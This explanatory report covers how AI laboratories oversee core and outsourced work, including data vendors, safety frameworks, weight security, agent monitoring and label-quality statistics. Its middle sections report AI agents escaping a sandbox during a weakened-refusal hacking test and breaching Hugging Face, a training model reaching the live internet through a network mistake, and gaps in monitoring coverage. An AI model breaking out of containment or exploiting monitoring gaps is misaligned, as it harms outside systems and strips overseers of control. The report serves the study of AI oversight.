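# Oversight of core and outsourced work in AI development

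## Who does which work in building an AI model

Large AI models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Programmers build a model by running software that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model weights, until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. They do not write its behaviour rule by rule. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model. People in the field use the word "laboratories" for the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

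A laboratory's own employees do the core work on the laboratory's own systems, sometimes through AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. The laboratory also outsources a good deal of work, to people ranging from doctors who write medical questions at home to office staff in Nairobi who label data on a night shift. Either kind of work can cause harm if it goes wrong, but the two do not necessarily get the same oversight, meaning people checking the work for safety.

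### From raw data to release

Development begins with data collection. A laboratory gathers text, code, images and sound, mostly with programs that copy public web pages, and licenses other collections from their owners. Employees usually run this part. AI companies also buy data made to order by individuals whom online platforms recruit for single tasks. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a listing that asked people for ten photographs and ten five-second videos of their identity documents. It paid $25 to Americans, $9 to Brazilians and $7 to Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans, and did not name the buyer.

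The next stage is pre-training, the largest training run. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to train the model on trillions of words, teaching it to predict the next fragment of text. The laboratory's employees do nearly all of this work, even when a cloud company owns the chips, because the run uses the laboratory's most closely held code and produces the model's weights. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions.

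Post-training turns that raw model into a usable product. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For some of this data, people write requests with good answers, and training pushes the model to imitate the answers. Laboratories also use human ratings. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score for training the main model. The newest kind of training material is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated task with an automatic score. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces the behavior that led to high scores.

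Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an idea of what such an environment contains. Surge AI, a data vendor (a firm that sells training data or labelling work to AI developers), built 50 simulated tax assignments with 1,789 files of messy client records. In one, a homeowner wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but left out that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. Surge AI made this set as a benchmark, a test for comparing models, rather than for training. But a training environment has the same parts, and someone who knows tax has to decide what a good answer must include.

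Employees choose what goes into post-training and run it. Vendors and their contractors supply much of the content.

Before a model is released, safety testers try to establish what harm it could do. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others do red teaming, which means attacking the model with hostile requests to see whether it produces harmful output. Employees usually run the main tests, and laboratories bring in specialist organisations for rare expertise or an independent view. Lower-paid data workers also take part. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) lists red teaming among the checks these workers perform on a model's output.

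Once a model is released, outsiders can use it through an app or an interface for software developers, or download its weights if the laboratory publishes them. Employees decide on the release and operate the service, but outsourced work continues. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, describes workers who test chatbots after deployment for false or harmful answers. Tubaro describes a less familiar job, which she calls impersonation, in which people assist or even replace the software when it cannot handle an unusual case.

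### Who hires, pays, instructs and dismisses

A laboratory hires, pays and directs its own employees, and it can dismiss them. The other arrangements split these four powers in different ways.

A staffing agency hires and pays workers and lends them to a client. The client's managers give the daily instructions and can end the assignment, after which the agency decides whether to place the worker elsewhere. A laboratory can also hire an individual contractor directly for a fixed task or period, and then choose not to renew the contract.

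Outsourcing firms take over a whole job and do it with their own staff, often from offices in countries with lower wages. The trade calls them business process outsourcing firms, or BPOs, and many also run call centres. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 major firms across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, whose clients are mainly North American and European. The 81 workers who answered the study's questionnaire reported short contracts and routine overwork. Officers of a content moderators' union helped write the study, so its respondents may not be typical of the workforce.

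The outsourcing firm formally holds all four powers, but a large client can exercise some of them from a distance. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviews a woman who worked for the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi. She worked in Meta's software and under Meta's tracking system. Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant in April 2026 after Meta gave notice to end the work.

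Workers on gig platforms, also known as crowdwork platforms, have no office and mostly work without a supervisor. They register online as independent contractors and accept tasks one at a time. They earn a set sum per task, and Silva notes that many platforms pay only if the client approves the result. According to Pidoux and colleagues, platforms differ from outsourcing firms in that software manages the work instead of people. A platform doesn't have to dismiss workers because it can stop offering them tasks.

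Some platforms resemble temp agencies for professionals. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies experts to AI developers, has an AI system interview applicants by video, then hires contractors by the hour. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a contractor there may stay on one project for weeks or months.

Specialist testers have weaker ties to the laboratory than any of these. They usually work for a separate organisation, which agrees with the laboratory on what they may see and test. The laboratory can withdraw that access, but it has no say over a tester's employment.

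Thomson Reuters reports that Keri Lloyd of the human rights consultancy Article One Advisors divides workers into in-house employees, staff of outsourcing firms and gig contractors. Most writers on the subject use a similar division, but firms do not always fit it. Silva lists Appen, one of the oldest vendors, as an outsourcing firm, while Dias found it paying Brazilians per post, as a gig platform would. Workers also may not know which company they are working for. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation in which Kenyans labelling data for the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data vendor. Dias adds that platforms often require a confidentiality agreement for a project without naming the client. Workers who do not know which laboratory a task is for can hardly warn it that the task is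 dangerous or faulty.

### How large the outsourced part is

SOMO's report, which Arends dates to March 2026, has the most careful map of the market. Silva used Crunchbase, a commercial company database, to identify almost 500 firms in AI data collection and labelling. She then searched press reports, trade union statements and company publications for intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, although much of the labour takes place in poorer countries.

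Thirty is a minimum, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, and Silva could count only the relationships that had become known in other ways. The five companies she studied also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The figure of 500 may be too high, because it includes firms that label footage for self-driving cars or products for online shops and may never work on a large language model.

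Revenue estimates are even less precise. Tubaro cites one research firm's estimate of $3.77 billion for the market in 2024, and Arends cites another firm's estimate of $1.2 billion. The two firms probably defined the industry differently, given the threefold gap, but both expect it to grow rapidly.

Silva's findings on dependence matter more for oversight than the totals. A single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while the client spreads its work over many vendors. Google accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. A client that provides so much of a vendor's revenue could presumably set safety conditions as easily as it sets prices and deadlines.

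Technology firms also own stakes in data-work companies. In June 2025 Meta announced it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google soon said it would stop using Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning its plans and data through a shared supplier. By one account, Google had accounted for $150 million of Scale AI's income, about a fifth of the total. A month later Scale AI announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Silva counts at least nine other data-work companies in which one or more of the five technology firms have invested.

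Headcounts for single vendors come mostly from the vendors themselves, and they mix people who worked recently with people who ever signed up. Mercor, for example, advertises more than 5 million experts in its network and over 400 employees of its own on a July 2026 page, but far fewer experts are actually working. Mint reported that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. A March 2026 feature from *The Verge*, excerpted by the research blog beSpacific, says around 30,000 people work on the platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day.

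Those last two numbers work out to about $133 per contractor per day. Mercor also advertises average pay of more than $95 an hour, and at that rate the average contractor would work less than an hour and a half a day. Even allowing for rounding and for people who skip days, most of these contractors must be working part-time, alongside another job or while looking for one. Mercor has about 75 of these contractors for each employee.

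Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates among its workers, according to the feature that beSpacific excerpted. That number probably describes the people available for work rather than those working regularly. Scale AI reported over 1,000 employees in August 2026 and $1 billion in payments to contributors. If those payments cover the company's whole history, they average less than $1,500 for each of the 700,000. A comparable figure for Surge AI is harder to find.

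### From cheap labels to paid experts

For most of its history the industry sold simple labour at very low prices. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people did small jobs that computers could not. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* recounts that they earned a few cents at a time. Amazon promised its cloud customers more than 500,000 contractors through the service. It shut the service permanently on September 30, 2026.

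Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. They turned to training data because so many AI developers were asking for professionals. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025. Mint reports rates of up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who take such work are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and new graduates with advanced degrees.

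This change probably happened because models now do much of the simple labelling. Developers still have to buy judgement, such as knowing that the homeowner in Surge AI's tax case needed to hear about a deadline. An expert's task also reveals more about a laboratory's plans than drawing a box round a pedestrian did, because it shows which skill the laboratory wants to improve next.

Some data work is still poorly paid. Dias puts average pay for it in Brazil at under $2 an hour. Appen's contractors there checked 40 posts and advertisements an hour for Meta, or one about every 90 seconds, and some pasted the material into ChatGPT to keep up. Mercor has caught contractors doing much the same, according to a spokeswoman quoted in Mint. Higher pay has therefore not ended the practice, and a laboratory that pays for human judgement may receive AI output instead at either pay level.

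### What counts as oversight

One of the three forms of oversight is safety review, which means checking a model, dataset or training task for possible harm before anyone uses or releases it. For example, a chemist does safety review when they read through a batch of purchased questions and remove those that explain how to make a nerve agent.

Safety monitoring means watching people, AI agents or systems during the work for signs of harm or misuse. For example, software can scan an agent's commands and alert an engineer when the agent tries to reach a computer outside its test.

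Access control is the set of rules and technical limits on who can see or change a model, dataset or system. Amazon applies a version of it to the data vendors it recommends to cloud customers. Silva found that Amazon screens these vendors for cybersecurity and technology controls, and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements.

Productivity monitoring tracks a worker's time, speed and accuracy for pay or discipline. It can use the same tools as safety monitoring, but it has a different purpose. The Sama employee whom Arends interviewed checked in with a biometric scan, and Meta's system then recorded her output and bathroom breaks. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to verify their hours and partly to stop them from handing the work to an AI system. Preventing that protects data quality, which is close to a safety concern. But a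 tracker that detects an idle keyboard will not detect a dangerous training task or someone copying the dataset unless a person has configured it to, so heavy surveillance of a workforce is poor evidence of safety monitoring.

The table sets the usual workers at each stage against the damage that a mistake or a leak there could do.

| Stage | Usual workers | Possible harm from an error or leak |
|---|---|---|
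| Data collection | Employees; gig workers for data made to order | Illegal or sabotaged material enters the training data; identity documents and private images leak |
| Pre-training | Employees, with AI agents under their direction | A flaw carries over into every later version; a thief who copies the weights has a working model |
| Post-training: written examples and ratings | Contractors on expert and gig platforms, staff of outsourcing firms and staffing agencies; employees run the training | The model learns wrong or dangerous answers; rivals learn which skills the laboratory is working on |
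| Post-training: RL environments | Employees, data vendors, contracted experts | A faulty score rewards cheating or harmful conduct; rivals obtain the tasks and scoring rules |
| Safety testing | Employees, specialist testers, contracted red teamers | A dangerous ability goes unnoticed; attackers learn which requests defeat the safeguards |
| Release | Employees; data workers who check output afterwards | A missing safeguard affects every user at once; nobody can recall weights after publication |

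## Safety review and security inside the laboratories

The leading laboratories publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company intends to take once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

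The companies also guard the model weights against theft and run software that monitors their AI agents. Although core work gets all three kinds of attention, OpenAI's own agents escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and attacked another company.

### What triggers a review and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It has four thresholds:

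- a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- a model that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind
- AI agents with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results, for example by interfering with the training of later models
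- a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research that doubles the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's specialists test models for these abilities and for tendencies such as deception. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which combines the results with a description of the safeguards and an argument about how much risk remains. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than earlier reports described. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model is significantly more dangerous.

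The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, normally receive the report after that decision. Both must approve the decision if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors would pose anyway. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge it. The Trust can also ask for a review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the Trust had not done so when Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August.

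Anthropic has voluntarily let outsiders examine its reasoning about risk. It gave METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, unpublished material behind its February 2026 risk report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A reviewer can publish such a finding but has no power to stop a release.

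GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right about the industry, but the change replaces the company's duty to stop with a duty to write a good argument.

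Anthropic can also revise its thresholds. In May 2026 it changed its threshold for new weapons from a model that could "significantly help" an attacker to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded in its August report that its models might give such attackers significant help, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold.

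OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI rates a model High or Critical if it reaches the relevant threshold. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with further risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over AI systems.

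OpenAI gave its first Critical rating on September 1, 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A Critical rating limits who gets a model but does not necessarily keep it off the market. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released another model with this rating on November 5 to a small group of vetted customers.

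Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its September 2025 framework, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Staff test for early warning signs so they have time to respond before a model reaches a threshold. Once it does, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company reviews it before an external launch. Google has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

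### Suppliers, contractors and training data

All three companies review a model, or the training run that produces it, rather than the people and firms who contributed to it. There is a reason for this, since a good test can reveal a dangerous ability in a finished model no matter who wrote the training data. But testers find only what they look for, and some of the harm that outsourced work can cause never shows up in the model. For instance, a data worker might use a model whose safeguards are off to get help with a weapon.

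In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people converse with its models and rate them for training. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that its February 2026 Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. The company had followed its review procedure, but the procedure did not cover these workers, who outnumbered its own staff many times over.

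The current policy touches on outside suppliers in only a few places. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic gives the example of a deployment partnership, a deal to make its models available to others. A large order for training data might also count as a major contract, but the policy does not require the officer to treat it as one.

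Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI systems search them, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". The systems would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training processes or data that conflict with the company's constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The search would presumably cover purchased data once it reached Anthropic's systems, but the company could not learn from it whether a vendor had screened its workers or kept the data secure beforehand. Anthropic has a separate process for checking the simulated tasks it trains on.

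Under the policy, Anthropic's own staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns. It makes no equivalent promise to vendors' workers, although they may be the first to see a dangerous task.

OpenAI has started to ask for review earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Laboratories buy some of the tasks for these runs, so a thorough safety case would have to cover those tasks. But the new requirements OpenAI set out a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covered training runs, tests and computer systems, and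 included no duties for the firms that supply data or labour.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and account checks that the laboratory normally applies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on this danger. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it could probably stop.

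| RAND security level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

Companies have since used the scale to describe their aims. Google DeepMind pairs its capability thresholds with recommended security levels that roughly follow RAND's. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need something like level 4 for models that cross its thresholds for new weapons or automated research, but this is a recommendation, and Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own. For the new weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use.

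The basic defence is to give very few people access to the weight files. Anthropic (2026) still lists the controls it planned in October 2024 on its policy's update page. Engineers would no longer have permanent high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get another employee's approval, and the access would then expire. Requiring two people means that one dishonest or deceived employee cannot take the weights alone. Most researchers would use tools that let them work with a model without accessing the files.

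Limits on outgoing traffic protect the weights even if an attacker gets in. The files are very large, so capping the rate at which data can leave the building's network slows copying and gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic put considerable effort into such caps for ASL-3, the security standard it activated in May 2025. The 2024 plan also called for central logs, automatic alerts when anyone uses critical files, and decoy weights that no legitimate user would have reason to open.

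Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that its computing clusters now blocked all outgoing traffic by default. It had also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The 2024 plan was to remove standing access to the weights, so some of that access had evidently remained for well over a year. The company began this work in April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI reports similar changes, including fewer standing privileges and stronger separation between its internal networks. Outsiders mostly have to take these claims on trust, because describing the defences in full would help attackers.

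The security claims are weakest on insiders. RAND expected a level 3 system to stop them, but Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover the most capable ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders controlled by a foreign state. The policy had previously excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting unrestricted help with weapons. It also argued that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. This reasoning is plausible for chemical and biological weapons but less convincing for models that can carry out cyberattacks, since a single buyer of a stolen copy could do a great deal of damage.

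American government usage generally counts contractors as insiders, because it defines insiders by authorised access rather than by employer. It is less clear whether Anthropic does. Its 2024 plans and 2025 exclusion refer to employees. Its 2026 policy mentions "employees and contractors" together once, in recommendations for the whole industry that advise controls strong enough to restrict everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for searching logs specifies that insiders include AI systems as well as humans, but not which humans. A contractor with an account on Anthropic's systems would still face the technical limits on that account. The uncertainty matters more for vetting and investigation, which depend on someone having decided that the contractor is among the people to be monitored.

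OpenAI's August post focuses on the risk that a model, or software that a model has compromised, will misuse its access. It does not separately discuss contractors or dishonest staff.

### Monitoring AI agents

Laboratories now give AI agents much of the access they give engineers. Agents write code, run experiments and work for hours without a person watching, so laboratories use other AI models to monitor them. Offline monitoring reviews the record of an agent's work afterward and reports anything suspicious. Real-time monitoring examines each action as it happens and can block it.

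By early 2026 Anthropic had an offline system for its internal coding agents. The company's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on this system and another on checking proposed code changes. Anthropic also confined its most autonomous agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, or had their actions checked by classifiers, which are small programs or models trained to recognise one kind of content or behaviour.

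The security blog rud.is (2026) highlighted the August Risk Report's admission that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic concluded that it had neglected to monitor its tests adequately. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. That became a problem when its models reached real computer systems during tests on a partner's badly configured equipment, an incident it disclosed on July 30. The company then built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest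 agents. When it searched the records of its recent internal tests, it found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but no harm to outside systems.

OpenAI had limited its monitoring in a similar way. Before the summer, it concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest, which were employees' use of models for practical work and its largest RL runs. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools.

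### The Hugging Face incident

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. On July 20, OpenAI established that the agents were probably its own.

In its first account, OpenAI said that the agents ran on a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing their hacking ability on an internal benchmark. It had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack requests, because the test could not measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to try. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but they found a previously unknown flaw and got out.

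OpenAI relied mostly on isolating the test, and when the isolation failed, no monitoring caught it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports an admission that OpenAI had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI's August post acknowledges only that monitoring did not apply to all runs. Whichever account is right, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until a week after the attack ended.

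Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so even a much slower system would have left time to intervene. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

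This was strictly core work, because OpenAI was testing its own models internally on its own systems. OpenAI had good reason to consider the test dangerous, since it had deliberately weakened the models' refusals. It did not monitor the test because it had decided in advance which activities were risky and had apparently left out testing for danger. Anthropic made much the same mistake with its human feedback platforms, although that work was outsourced.

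### Training pauses and new controls

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each job before letting it resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research jobs involving Astra and cybersecurity remained on hold until they could meet a stricter standard.

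OpenAI used the time to widen its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which study the model's reasoning and actions over the whole task. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI made the system compulsory for all RL training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for every use of Astra with tools.

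OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. That may help explain why both companies previously monitored only selected work or samples.

In September, a second failure occurred when a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to reach the live internet. This time the monitoring worked. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began examining the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reported that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. When training resumed on October 1, the models no longer had internet access, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian outlet The Insider.

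The isolation failed again two months after OpenAI began to strengthen it. This supports the company's decision not to rely on isolation alone. It also means OpenAI's claims about its new barriers deserve some caution until the barriers have held for longer.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop the company's models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the mechanism. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service whether that job may continue. If a monitoring system orders a stop, the service refuses further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If the service breaks down, it refuses all requests. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models, rather than in the code for individual jobs, because researchers constantly change that code. Any research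 job that uses AI agents must also have an approved safety case.

OpenAI brought these measures together in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Teams of its strongest models continually test the barriers. Once a model has left research, employees' agents can still have broad access, and the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls over what it may do.

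OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four outside organisations that will work in a secure environment on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and the right to publish. The assessors will examine how OpenAI's models behave, how well its safeguards work and whether its monitoring is reliable, and they could find a gap in the monitoring before an AI agent does.

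## Checks on bought training data and training environments

Frontier safety frameworks require tests of the finished model and leave bought training material mostly to ordinary quality control. Vendors and laboratories inspect ratings, written answers and simulated tasks, mainly to check whether workers followed the instructions. These checks catch careless work well but are much worse at catching errors that are rare or that every worker makes in the same way, and a harmful error can easily be either.

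### One rating, from instructions to training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the model writes two answers. One is friendly and says yes. The other is duller but warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist. A laboratory pays someone to choose the better answer, and that choice becomes one item of human feedback.

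The item begins with instructions that tell raters what "better" means. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) points out that small groups of researchers and developers usually write such instructions, and that the people below them tend to treat them as beyond dispute. The writers check their own text for clarity and completeness, but these aims conflict because complete instructions tend to be long, and raters struggle with long instructions. In this example, the writers would have to decide whether a missing warning outweighs a pleasant tone. If they forget to, everyone who works on the item later will lack that guidance.

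The laboratory then sends the job to a vendor, which screens workers before they start. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the feature from *The Verge* and *New York Magazine* that beSpacific excerpted, describes this stage at Mercor through a former journalist it calls Katya. She had an interview with an AI system, signed a contract, and agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. These steps help the vendor confirm that she is who she claims to be and can write, but they do not test whether she would recognise a dangerous answer about medicines.

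One of Katya's projects resembled the ibuprofen case. She rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. She received the offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed. Managers on her previous project had called the buyer only "the client" and had not explained what the data was for. A rater who isn't told this can check an answer against the written criteria but cannot easily judge whether the criteria suit the product.

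Reviewers then check the raters' work. On Katya's first project, finished work went on to other workers. Some people at Mercor write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, and others grade those rubrics. A reviewer of the ibuprofen item would normally check whether the rater had applied the criteria properly, so if the criteria reward friendliness and omit warnings, a conscientious reviewer will approve the wrong choice.

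When the batch reaches the laboratory, its staff can compare ratings of the same item, read a sample and discard work they distrust. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes this stage, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of the ten looked through some of the labels to see whether they passed what they called a "sniff test". The interviewees were researchers in North America rather than staff of AI data vendors, so a large laboratory may do more, but the basic methods are the same across the field.

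The accepted ratings then train the second model, which predicts human preferences and scores the main model. The second model learns a pattern from thousands of choices, and nobody can find a single choice about ibuprofen by reading the model. The best time to check whether a batch would teach something harmful is therefore before this training. Anthropic's planned automatic search for training data that conflicts with its constitution would add such a check at that point.

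### What the standard checks can find

In the simplest check, the vendor mixes items whose correct answers it already knows into a worker's tasks. Researchers call these answers gold labels, and they often come from experts. If a worker gets too many wrong, the worker may need more training, or the vendor may discard the work.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 ratings contains 50 such test items, and 1 per cent of the ratings are wrong at random. The chance that any one test item is right is 0.99. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 0.61. So the chance that the test items expose any error at all is

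1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or about 39 per cent.

The batch will more often than not get a perfect score on the test items while containing nine or ten wrong ratings. If a careless worker got 10 per cent wrong, the same 50 items would expose at least one error 99.5 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the 1 per cent error rate, the vendor would need about 300 test items, nearly a third of the batch. It would be paying for all of those ratings despite already having the answers.

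This arithmetic assumes that errors fall at random, which is optimistic. If all ten wrong ratings concern medicines and none of the test items does, the test will catch none of them. Test items that do not represent the whole range of the data will miss the same kind of mistake every time. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed this point from experience.

Repeated labelling means giving the same item to several people and keeping the majority answer. It works very well against independent mistakes. If three raters each independently get 10 per cent of items wrong, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent, which is the chance that exactly two err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) plus the chance that all three do (0.1³). But if all three have misread the instructions in the same way, the majority is wrong as often as each rater, and the laboratory has paid for two extra labels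 per item without improving accuracy.

Laboratories and researchers also calculate how much raters agree. The percentage of items they agree on can mislead when one rating is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge whether answers are safe. Each rates 90 per cent of the answers "safe", and they agree on 90 per cent. If both had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both say "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of answers and both say "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance.

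Cohen's kappa, a widely used agreement score, subtracts that luck. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The 90 per cent agreement becomes a middling 0.44 because nearly all of it is on harmless answers. In a batch of 100 answers, for example, both raters call 85 safe and 5 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 10. They therefore agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flags as unsafe.

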